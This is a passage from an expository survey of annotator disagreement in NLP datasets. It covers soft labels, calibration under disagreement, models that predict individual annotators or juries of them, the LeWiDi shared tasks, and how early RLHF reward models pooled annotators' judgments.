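The researchers also tested whether people disagree because isolated sentences lack context and each person fills the gaps differently. They built new pairs from Wikipedia by swapping one word for a related one, and showed people just the two words, the full sentences, or a whole paragraph followed by the hypothesis. More context increased disagreement, with the variance of the ratings rising from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could raise the variance by itself. But the advantage of the mixture over the single Gaussian also grew, from 0.11 for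 words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, and tiredness alone should not create separate peaks.

The two peaks rule out random noise around a single answer, but not shared mistakes. If a quarter of annotators misread a sentence in the same way, the mixture will have a second peak, which will show up again in the hidden ratings.

### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected more labels on more items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, or 464,500 in all. The researchers took about two thirds of the items from two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing only those on which the original five annotators had split three to two. The rest come from a dataset in which annotators choose which of two events better explains how a story got from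 its beginning to its end.

The researchers could not use agreement to check quality because they were measuring disagreement. Instead, they gave applicants an entry test made up of items on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed. They also hid tests of the same kind in the real work, as one in every ten items. For the SNLI and MNLI items, 39.9% of applicants failed the entry test and 14.1% were blocked later.

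Three-to-two splits turned out to conceal quite different things:

| Premise, shortened | Hypothesis, shortened | First 5 labels | Next 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person glides with a huge parachute | The person is falling to safety | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 50 entailment, 50 neutral |
| A woman on a bench wears headphones | She is listening to music | 3 entailment, 2 neutral | 7 entailment, 93 neutral |
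| Adrin's hands cock a pair of pistols | Adrin is preparing to fire | 3 neutral, 2 entailment | 94 entailment, 5 neutral, 1 contradiction |

In the last two rows, nearly all of the hundred annotators agree on a label other than the gold label. Among the contested items, the majority label changed for 25% of those from SNLI and 32% of those from MNLI. The changed items make up about 4% of the full SNLI development set and about 5% of the full MNLI development set.

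The parachute split is the kind of disagreement that persists. To test persistence more generally, Nie and colleagues had a separate group of people label 200 items from each source, with 100 new labels per item. They compared the two groups' label distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI, so the second group split in nearly the same way as the first.

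Language models of the time did much worse. Nie and colleagues trained nine of them on the ordinary SNLI and MNLI labels and compared their probabilities with the shares of annotators who chose each label. On SNLI, the distances ranged from 0.22 to 0.24, against 0.38 for a baseline that gives all three labels equal probability. On MNLI, they ranged from 0.31 to 0.32, slightly worse than the baseline's 0.30.

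Accuracy was a poor guide to this ability. RoBERTa-large matched the new majority label on 64% of the MNLI items, and the much smaller DistilBERT on 51%. Yet DistilBERT had the lower Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human shares, 0.67 against 0.87. That measure heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to a label that people do choose, so a less accurate model can score better by spreading its probability across the labels. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found a similar mismatch with BERT, even on pairs where its top label was the same as people's. These results are to be expected from the gold-label loss, which rewards certainty about the majority label regardless of how many people chose another.

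The models' accuracy also fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues question whether competing for higher accuracy on the low-agreement items is worthwhile, since a model can do little better there than guess which label will win a close vote.

### When soft labels beat gold labels

By 2021 there were enough datasets for a systematic comparison. In *Learning from Disagreement* (2021), Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues surveyed the evidence across language and vision tasks and compared the main training methods. They used both hard evaluation, which checks a model's top answer against the gold label, and soft evaluation, which compares the model's probabilities with the share of annotators who chose each label.

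The ranking of methods depended heavily on the evaluation, and also on the data. Uma and colleagues found that on large datasets with many judgments per item from good annotators, training on soft labels alone beat training on aggregated labels, and even on expert gold labels, under both evaluations. On other datasets, combining gold and soft labels generally gave the best results in hard evaluation. A likely reason is that three annotators can produce only four different shares for a yes-or-no question, so a single careless vote moves the target by a third. CIFAR-10H, with 51 judgments per image and regular attention checks, comes close to the favorable conditions, but most NLP datasets fall far short of them.

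Recent results are similarly mixed. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which deals with arguments that leave a step unstated, soft labels raised the share of implicit cases that the model caught from 0.608 to 0.706. Annotators disagree most on these cases, and majority voting tends to label them "none". The soft-label model also had a different training objective, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the disagreement. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a test on Arabic comments about women and men, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the models predicted controversy more often than the annotations showed it. The models were also only slightly better than a simple word-count baseline at identifying the comments people would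 disagree about.

Annotator disagreement became the subject of shared tasks, open competitions in which teams work on the same data. These ran from *SemEval-2021 Task 12* (2021) to a third edition, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025). Meanwhile, other researchers moved on to modelling individual annotators.

### How much of the variation is error?

Disagreement can persist among a hundred annotators and still result from error. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a failed attempt to collect NLI labels for sentences such as "she began the book", where the reader has to supply a verb like "reading". Annotators disagreed even though typically only one label was correct, because they found it hard to imagine a scenario other than the first that came to mind. Collecting more labels would have given a more precise measure of how often they made this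 mistake.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, identified labelling errors by asking annotators to review their own work. Four annotators, most of them master's students in computational linguistics, labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label and had to explain each label in a sentence, which produced 1,933 explained labels. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

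One premise states that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece. Does it follow that they can cost as much as $5? One annotator first answered yes, one answered no, and two chose neutral because the premise gives no upper limit. In the second round, the annotators who had answered yes and no both rejected their own explanations, leaving only neutral. A soft label would have recorded a three-way split. (Two of the other annotators were happy to accept the explanation for "no" that its own author had given up on.)

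In the first round, the annotators gave 878 labels, counting each label once per item, or 1.76 labels per item. Of these, 129 were errors by this definition. Removing them leaves 1.50 labels per item, so errors accounted for about a third of the excess over one label per item. Under a stricter test, which keeps only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accept, 1.28 labels per item remain. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the self-check and to 0.69 after the peer check.

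The self-check is the better of the two tests for this purpose, because letting peers reject an explanation brings back a kind of majority vote. But someone who reads three explanations for another answer may give in rather than discover a mistake. The items were also ones on which people had already disagreed, so the error rate may differ elsewhere. Still, a good deal of the variation remained after a deliberate attempt to remove it, in which careful annotators had every chance to withdraw their answers.

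Vote counts were a weak guide to which labels were errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators had chosen them. Of the 100 least popular, 35 were errors, compared with the 15 expected by chance. The people who gave the other 65 stood by them. A ranking based on peers' judgments of the explanations had 47 errors in its top 100, and one based on judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4, which also read the explanations, had 46. Chew and colleagues later used the same data to estimate item difficulty and stable differences between annotators.

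### Calibration when people disagree

Developers often want to know whether a model's confidence can be trusted. A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with 90% confidence, 90% are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

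Calibration error is normally calculated by counting a model's answer as correct when it matches the majority label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can penalise a model for predicting human disagreement accurately. Suppose 70% of people call each of a hundred comments toxic. A model that gives each comment a 0.7 probability of being called toxic predicts people perfectly, but its calibration error is 0.3, because its confidence is 0.7 and its accuracy against the majority label is 1. A model that labels every comment toxic with complete certainty has an error of zero.

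The effect is large on real data. On the SNLI part of ChaosNLI, a hypothetical model that outputs the exact share of annotators who chose each label would have a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, whose top answer was right only 74% of the time, had an error of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a model's raw outputs by a constant to make it less confident in all its predictions, cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03.

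Baan and colleagues proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the annotators' shares on each item instead. Their main measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. If seven of ten people call a comment toxic and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.2. By this measure temperature scaling barely helped, reducing RoBERTa's average distance from 0.26 to 0.22. It produced fewer very bad predictions but also fewer nearly perfect ones. Of their two other measures, one compares how evenly the two distributions are spread across the labels, and the other checks whether they rank the labels in the same order. *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026) later proposed a calibration measure for probabilistic labels.

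To estimate how well a model could realistically do, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 votes on each item and used each label's share of them as a prediction. RoBERTa's errors ranged far higher than those of the samples, with or without temperature scaling. The comparison slightly favors the samples, because the 20 votes are among the 100 used to score them.

All these measures treat every vote as part of the target, and Baan and colleagues acknowledge that separating real disagreement from noise is still a challenge. On the question about newspaper preprints, a model that answered "neutral" with certainty would have a distance of 0.5 from the four annotators' first answers, but 0 from the answers they still accepted a month or more later.

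## Modelling who disagrees: perspectivism from 2021

A soft label records what share of annotators chose each label, but not which annotators chose it. Suppose three of ten annotators call each of two comments toxic. On the first comment, the three have nothing obvious in common. On the second, they are the only annotators who belong to the group the comment mocks. Both comments get a soft label of 0.3, and a model that predicted soft labels perfectly would treat them alike. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, argue that people who build classifiers usually need to know who dissents and why, not just how many.

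From about 2021, NLP researchers began to treat modelling who disagrees as a research programme. They wanted datasets to record who gave each label, and models to predict how particular people would label an item.

### The perspectivist programme

*We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell et al., 2021) attributes disagreement to the annotator, the text and the occasion on which the annotator reads it. The paper argues that researchers should grade models on contested items too, rather than clean up datasets or test models only on items where annotators agree. One way to do this is to compare a model's probabilities with a soft label. A stricter way, which Basile proposed in 2020, is to have the model predict each annotator's label and check each prediction against that annotator's answer.

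Basile tried the stricter method on synthetic annotations, separately varying how ambiguous the items were and how strongly an annotator's background affected the answer. The two effects were distinguishable. But Basile built the background effect into the simulation, so the results couldn't show how large that effect is among real annotators.

Cabitza, Campagner and Basile call the position perspectivism in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2023, first released as a preprint in 2021). A weak perspectivist collects labels from several people and may then combine them into one, even by majority vote. A strong perspectivist keeps all the labels through training or testing. The weak version is easy to satisfy, since the ten-person panels that Snow and colleagues used in 2008 would qualify. The strong version was in use before it had this name. For example,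 Cabitza and colleagues list the method of repeating each training item once per vote, which de Marneffe and colleagues had used with news sentences in 2012.

The programme concerns what Plank in 2022 named human label variation, the differences that remain once mistakes are set aside. Those mistakes are hard to identify. Cabitza and colleagues cite a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images and none of them agreed with the majority more than 89% of the time. They take this as evidence that majority labels can fail to represent any individual annotator, though the dissenting experts may have been wrong on some images.

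Strong perspectivism also needed data that few projects had published. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) sort datasets by how much they disclose. Most give one label per item. Some give the share of annotators who chose each label, some give every annotator's labels under an anonymous ID, and a few add details about the annotators, such as race, age or survey answers. They urge developers to publish each annotator's labels, to add demographic details where they can do so responsibly, and to document how they recruited annotators.

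To show what a majority vote hides, they used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each annotator agreed with the majority label. In a dataset of Reddit posts labelled for emotion, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority on disgust. In a sentiment dataset, about a third of the 1,481 annotators agreed very poorly with the majority. If anything, these figures understate the disagreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority.

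There was a good case for publishing individual labels, but a weaker one for expecting annotators' race or gender to explain them. In the sentiment data, white annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). (The reported test implies 2,390 observations, which is odd for a dataset with 1,481 annotators.) This gap of 0.05 is small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which is about 0.27. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

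### One output per annotator

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) tested annotator-level models on the Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen annotators labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post.

One could train 18 separate classifiers, each on one person's labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried this, but their preferred design shares most of the work. A language model, BERT, turns each post into a list of 768 numbers. Each annotator then has a small output layer of their own, called a head, which turns those numbers into a prediction of that annotator's label. Training minimizes

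$$L = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in A_i} \ell\big(f_j(h(x_i)),\, y_{ij}\big)$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the shared representation of post $i$, $f_j$ is annotator $j$'s head, $A_i$ is the set of annotators who labelled the post, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy against their actual label $y_{ij}$. A post with labels from three people adjusts those three heads and leaves the other 15 alone, but it also adjusts the shared representation, so every head benefits indirectly.

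The model labels a new post by combining its 18 heads' predictions in a vote. The table gives the F1 score of these labels against the gold labels. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are hateful with the share of hateful posts that the model flags.

| Model | F1 against majority label | Training time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One classifier trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
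| 18 separate classifiers | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| Shared model with 18 heads | 59.5 | 22.3 |

The shared model predicted the majority label better than a classifier trained on majority labels. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that this is because majority labels can contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. For example, two posts may contain the same slur, but one panel outvotes the annotator who objects to it and the other does not. A model that learns each annotator's labels separately doesn't have to learn from that contradiction.

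The gain depended on having many labels from each person. The Gab annotators had each labelled about 4,800 posts. On the Reddit emotion data, where some annotators had contributed fewer than a hundred labels, the shared model beat the ordinary classifier on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, the shared model did better on four of the six, but by margins well within the variation between runs.

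The heads also give a measure of uncertainty. If a share $p$ of them vote "hate", the variance of the votes is $p(1-p)$, which is largest for an even split. This variance tracked the real annotators' disagreement better than two standard measures of a classifier's confidence did. It was also useful for catching errors, since it averaged 0.17 on posts the model got wrong and 0.05 on those it got right. However, an ordinary single-output model trained to predict the amount of disagreement directly did about as well as the heads, with a correlation of 0.47. Predicting how much annotators will disagree may therefore not require modelling them individually.

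A middle course is to model groups of like-minded annotators. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree with each other and trains on the clusters. Its best versions beat both majority-vote models and models of single annotators, and they have fewer outputs to train than the single-annotator models. Because the clusters are based on annotators' answers, the method doesn't assume which demographic traits matter.

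### Choosing a jury

A separate head for each person is impractical when thousands of people have labelled a few items each. Gordon and colleagues used a dataset like this, with 107,620 social media comments and five ratings per comment. The ratings came from a pool of 17,280 people, who rated about 31 comments each on average. The scale ran from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two annotators of the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

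The model's design comes from recommender systems, which predict things like which films a customer will enjoy. It represents the comment, the annotator and each of the annotator's demographic groups as lists of numbers learned during training. A network then combines these lists to predict the annotator's rating. The group lists let the model make a reasonable guess about someone with few ratings, and the individual list captures how that person differs from the group. Film recommenders can usually use other customers' ratings of the same film, but this model has to predict ratings for comments that nobody in its training data has rated.

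On 5,000 such comments, a standard classifier that ignores who is rating missed the actual ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Adding demographic groups reduced this error to 0.81, and adding individual identities reduced it to 0.61, so about two thirds of the improvement came from knowing the particular person. The standard classifier was also much worse for some groups than others, with an error of 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators. The full model reduced these errors to 0.65 and 0.62.

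These predictions allow a practitioner, such as the moderator of an online community, to decide whose judgment counts. The practitioner fills twelve seats by description, for example six women and six men, or four Black women and eight people of any kind. The software draws annotators who fit, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the twelve. It then repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and takes the median:

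$$V(x) = \operatorname*{median}_{t = 1, \dots, 100} \; \frac{1}{12} \sum_{j \in J_t} \hat{r}_j(x)$$

Here $J_t$ is the $t$-th jury and $\hat{r}_j(x)$ is juror $j$'s predicted rating of comment $x$. A verdict of 1 or more means the comment is toxic. The software also reports how many of the juries would have decided otherwise, so the practitioner can see how much the verdict depends on which jurors were drawn.

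It can also find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse a verdict. Suppose members of one group would rate a comment 0.6 on average and members of another would rate it 2.0. A jury with nine members from the first group and three from the second averages 0.95, so the comment stays up. Replacing one juror from the first group with one from the second raises the average to 1.07, and the comment is removed. A single toxicity score of 0.95 would not show that changing one juror could reverse the decision.

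Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and similar sites to design a jury for an imaginary platform. They analysed 16 of the juries, leaving out two whose designers had used the category "other" to mean "anyone". The share of non-white members in the juries was 2.9 times that in the dataset's annotator pool, which was 74% white, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. For the kinds of jurors the moderators chose, the model's average error on individual ratings was 0.62, compared with 1.05 for the standard classifier.

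The juries the moderators chose reversed the standard classifier's decision on about 14% of comments. Annotators had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest, 46.4% of the time compared with 37.2%. But the comparison changes both the jury's membership and the model that makes the predictions. Some decisions might have flipped even with a jury that matched the original annotators, so 14% is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of the moderators' choices.

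No comment in the dataset has twelve ratings, so the verdicts could not be checked against twelve real people. The closest test used 550 comments with ten ratings each. The model's prediction of the ten people's average rating was off by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Much of this advantage comes from giving the model the identities of the ten people.

The method makes the choice of jury explicit but offers no guidance on who should be on it. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a practitioner could pick a racist jury and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that users can object to it.

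### Predicting the view of the group a text targets

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, wanted a system that doesn't need a person to pick the jury, because that person might fail to recognise whom a comment insults or might choose people likely to agree with them. They hold that members of the group a comment may harm are usually well placed to judge it, because they have the relevant experience and bear the consequences.

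Their system has two parts. One is a language model that identifies the group or groups a comment targets. The other predicts how a given annotator would rate the comment, using a plain-English description of that annotator, for example a white woman aged 55 to 64 with a bachelor's degree. The description can also include survey answers, such as whether the person has been a target of toxic comments. The system then finds the annotators who belong to the targeted group and predicts their ratings.

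The researchers used the same source of ratings as Gordon and colleagues, and compared several kinds of information about the annotator:

| Information given to the model | Average error, individual ratings | Average error, variance among annotators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment only | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| Comment and annotator ID | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| Comment and demographics | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Comment and survey answers | 0.79 | 1.00 |
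| Comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Survey answers about life online were as useful as demographics. An annotator's race, which social media they use, and whether they think toxic posts are a problem were together as useful as the full set of demographic questions. A project could therefore better protect annotators' privacy by leaving out questions about sexual orientation or religion.

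Annotator IDs made the predictions worse here, although they accounted for most of the gain in Jury Learning. An arbitrary ID has no meaning for a language model to interpret, whereas a recommender system is designed to learn from such IDs. The recommender is still more accurate (0.61 against 0.69), but it needs earlier ratings from the same person, while a written description could in principle cover someone who has never rated anything.

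For annotators in the group that the system predicted a comment targets, the average error on individual ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.73, and the error on the group's average rating fell from 0.76 to 0.59. The researchers checked the predicted target groups by hand for 100 comments and found that they were exactly right for 58% and at least partly right for 81%. When the predicted group is wrong, the system may accurately predict the opinions of people the comment doesn't concern. The approach is also harder to apply when a comment sets two groups against each other and each might claim to be the one harmed.

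### From comments to chatbots

Most of this work concerned text written by people. In 2023, Aroyo, Díaz, Prabhakaran and colleagues released DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), a dataset that applied the same ideas to chatbots. Annotators read conversations between a person and a chatbot and judged whether the replies were safe. The dataset keeps every judgment along with the annotator's demographic details, and has far more judgments per conversation than the usual three or five, so researchers can compare how different groups judged the same conversation.

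The DICES data is close to what reward models learn from, since each record contains a conversation, a machine's reply and a human judgment of that reply. But DICES was a resource for evaluating chatbots and did not offer a new way to train them.

### The shared tasks

Several of the same researchers also ran the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks. Uma and colleagues organized the first in 2021, with text and image datasets. According to Basile and colleagues, models that took disagreement into account nearly always came closest to the annotators' soft labels. This is unsurprising because cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident predictions on items that divide annotators. More than 100 teams downloaded the data but few took part, and only one of the tasks, on humour, was plainly subjective.

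The 2023 edition moved to misogyny, hate speech and offensive language, in English and Arabic. It drew submissions from 30 teams. Systems still had to predict soft labels and majority labels. Predicting individual annotators' labels became a separate task only in the third edition.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes that edition, which had four datasets. Two large datasets with hundreds of annotators covered sarcasm in English conversations, rated from 1 to 6, and irony in social media replies in nine languages. In each of the other two, the same four annotators labelled all 500 items. One contains ratings of how close two questions are in meaning, from −5 to 5, and the other contains the first-round labels from VariErr NLI.

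Teams could predict the soft label for each item, each annotator's label, or both. For categories such as "ironic", the organizers scored soft labels by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares, which is twice the total variation distance that Baan and colleagues used. For rating scales they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the predicted probability along the scale to match the ratings. If $F$ and $G$ are the predicted and actual cumulative shares, it is

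$$W = \sum_{k} |F(k) - G(k)|$$

One reply in the sarcasm data got ratings of 1, 1, 2 and 3. A model that put all its probability on 1 would have a Wasserstein distance of 0.75, and one that put it all on 6 would have a distance of 4.25. The Manhattan distances would be 1 and 2, and a prediction of 4 would count as badly as a prediction of 6. The same choice of measure arises in evaluating any model that outputs a distribution over ordered scores.

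For annotator-level predictions, the organizers used the error rate on categories and, on rating scales, the average gap as a fraction of the scale. These are the results for the three best teams (lower is better):

| | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators in dataset | 872 | 506 | 4 | 4 |
| Opt-ICL (large language model) | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
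| DeMeVa (large language model) | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter (smaller BERT model) | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| Always the most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |

Teams using large language models took the top two places overall in both tasks. Both teams put examples of an annotator's past labels in the prompt and asked the model to predict that person's next one. Opt-ICL first trained its model further on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then used as many examples as would fit in the prompt. DeMeVa used ten per annotator. A third team asked a language model for many answers and tried to select the best. This technique works in mathematics but didn't transfer well, and averaging the answers was more reliable.

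The smaller model won on the two datasets with four annotators. On those datasets, all three leading teams also used short explanations that the annotators had written for their labels, which ordinary datasets don't contain.

On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than a baseline that predicts the same answer for every annotator, and it reduced the error rate by less than three percentage points. The organizers suggest that the large number of annotators made the task difficult. That can't be the whole explanation, because the sarcasm data have even more annotators, with fewer labels from each, yet Opt-ICL cut the error there by about a third.

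All three top teams calculated their soft labels from their predictions for individual annotators. The organizers conclude that understanding individual annotators improves predictions in general. But two specialist teams tied for first place on soft labels without modelling annotators. PromotionGo tied for first on irony with an ensemble trained directly on the distance measure, and Uncertain Mis(Takes) tied for first on inference by generating 128 explanations per item and measuring how much they conflicted.

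Annotator-level models also have an advantage in this kind of contest that has little to do with how well they model a population. Suppose 30% of all possible annotators would call a reply ironic. A model that predicts exactly 0.3 will still have an average Manhattan distance of about 0.35 from the votes of a random panel of five, because small panels vary. Opt-ICL's winning score on irony, where items typically had five annotators, was 0.42. A model that is given the identities of the five panel members can score better than one that predicts the true population share, but this doesn't help a developer who wants to know what the public thinks of a new reply.

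The 2025 competition also didn't test whether systems could predict the judgments of new annotators, which is the case that matters most in practice. Every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data.

### Guidelines, samples and demographic stand-ins

Perspectivism assumes that researchers want to know what annotators think, but in many projects they don't. In 2022 Röttger and colleagues distinguished two ways of collecting labels, which the survey *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* summarizes. Prescriptive annotation gives people a policy to apply and "discourages annotator subjectivity". Descriptive annotation invites them to use their own judgment, so that researchers can model a range of beliefs. If a platform has a written rule about slurs, an annotator who ignores it has made a mistake, and modelling that annotator's perspective would reproduce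 the mistake.

A perspectivist can accept this for projects that have a policy. Problems arise when dataset creators ask whether a comment is "toxic" without defining the word, then treat the answers as if everyone had followed the same rule. Choosing between the two kinds of annotation before collecting labels would settle how to interpret disagreement, but not who should write the policy. Annotators' own views can also still influence their labels when there is a written policy. In their 2024 paper on perspectivism, Fleisig and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more willing to say that an outfit had the features a dress code bans than to say that it broke the dress code, apparently because they were thinking about what would happen to the wearer.

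The same paper is sympathetic to perspectivism but questions whether the usual data can support it. Mechanical Turk workers are younger and more often white than the US population. Many projects don't limit how much one person can label, so a few people may supply most of the data. Panels are also small. If a group makes up 10% of the annotator pool, a random panel of five will include at least one member 41% of the time, but two or more only 8%. So for the great majority of comments, there is no direct evidence of whether members of that group agree with each other.

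Models such as Gordon and colleagues' deal with this by using information from similar people, which is why they can work with only 31 ratings per person. This is riskiest for the smallest groups. Gordon and colleagues' test data contain only 54 annotators who are Hispanic, male and conservative, and a model could predict such a person's views largely from people who share just one or two of those traits. Their interface does not allow jurors from a group with too few annotators and prompts the practitioner to collect more data. This rule is sensible, but it limits the method to groups that are already reasonably well represented.

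Demographic groups may also be poor stand-ins for opinions. Fleisig and colleagues review studies in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, each alone, did not effectively predict disagreement about hate speech. Similarly, in Jury Learning, individual identities helped about twice as much as groups did. In the 2025 competition, Opt-ICL gained a lot from annotators' past labels and almost nothing from their demographics, though another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

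Fleisig and colleagues reply that prediction is only one reason to record who annotators are. They argue that people from different backgrounds ought to have a say even when they mostly agree, and that a group that agrees with others on average may differ sharply on a few topics. These are good reasons to recruit such people but weaker reasons to simulate them. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein warned in 2023 against using predicted opinions as a substitute for asking people. They suggest using the predictions to find comments where it is worth collecting more labels from a particular community.

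Data quality is also harder to control, because perspectivists, like Nie and colleagues with ChaosNLI, can't screen annotators by how well they agree with others. Fleisig and colleagues mention alternatives, including control items with an obvious answer and checks on how long annotators take. These catch annotators who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and waver between answers.

Most systems still have to produce one answer. Fleisig and colleagues observe that even perspectivist researchers mostly test their models against majority labels, because there is no accepted way to judge a single output when people want different things. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept their 18 annotators' labels separate throughout training, then took a majority vote to compare their model with an ordinary classifier.

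## One reward for many people: RLHF and safety agendas, 2017–2023

Models like the one by Gordon and colleagues keep annotators' judgments separate until someone has to make a decision. RLHF developed in the same years, largely among researchers worried about AI safety, and its reward models pooled all annotators' judgments from the start.

### A fixed rate of random answers

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the robotics tasks. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in under an hour to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips, a task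 with no ready-made score.

They recorded each judgment as a distribution over the two clips. A clear choice put all the weight on one clip, a tie put half on each, and pairs the annotator couldn't compare were left out. The distribution had the form of a soft label but expressed only one person's indecision. The mathematics refers to a single "human overseer", although several contractors sometimes labelled the same run.

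Christiano and colleagues did allow for mistakes. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. Half of those random answers land on each clip, so if $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips,

$$P(A \succ B) = 0.9\,\sigma(r_A - r_B) + 0.05$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumed a 10% chance that a rater would answer at random, on the grounds that people make errors at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. In the plain Bradley–Terry model, the error rate falls towards zero as the difference in reward between the clips grows.

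This assumption affects how the model treats a minority. If 30% of answers favor B, the best-fitting gap is 0.96 instead of 0.85, because the model counts five of those 30 points as chance. If 5% or fewer favor B, it can count all of them as chance, and the gap can grow without limit. Treating minority answers this way is sensible when the question is whether a robot has fallen over. Dawid and Skene had the same idea of annotator error, but they estimated each person's error rates from the data.

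Christiano and colleagues mostly use "disagreement" to mean disagreement among an ensemble of reward models, usually three. To reduce epistemic uncertainty, their algorithm showed people the clips on which the ensemble's predictions varied most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Christiano and colleagues treat disagreement between people as a possible nuisance. On Atari games, human feedback was often only as useful as simulated feedback with 40% fewer labels, and they offer inconsistency between contractors as one of three explanations.

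### Who the annotators were and how often they agreed

Applying the method to language raised harder questions than whether a robot had fallen over. Three projects set the pattern:

| | Reddit summaries (OpenAI, 2020) | InstructGPT (OpenAI, 2022) | Helpful and harmless assistant (Anthropic, 2022) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators | At least 36 | About 40 | About 20 supplied some 80% of the data |
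| Agreement | 72% with each other | 73% with each other | 63% with the researchers |
| Usual labels per comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quality control | Training, feedback, dismissals | Screening test, detailed instructions | Spot checks of annotators' writing |

Two people choosing at random between two responses agree half the time, so 72% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.44 and 63% to 0.26. The first is close to the alpha of 0.45 that Wulczyn and colleagues got for personal attacks.

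Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired annotators to apply that standard. Röttger and colleagues later called this approach prescriptive annotation. In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, annotators had liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. This time the researchers trained annotators on comparisons that the researchers had already judged, explained their own choices, and dismissed the lowest performers.

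The researchers' judgments were an uncertain standard. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73%. When the researchers had discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%.

One post on which annotators split came from a woman who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother had left when she was 14. One summary mentioned her worries about the dress and the bridal party, but claimed that she had doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite said. The other accurately reported her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law, but left out most of the post. Four annotators chose the first and three the second. Nobody need have been careless, since a reader can reasonably care more about coverage or more about accuracy. (Stiennon and colleagues picked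 this case from ten to illustrate that trade-off.)

They usually bought one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Where they had enough labels to take a vote, the majority of three annotators matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single annotator. Removing low-confidence labels made the reward model worse, and removing the annotators who agreed least with others didn't improve it.

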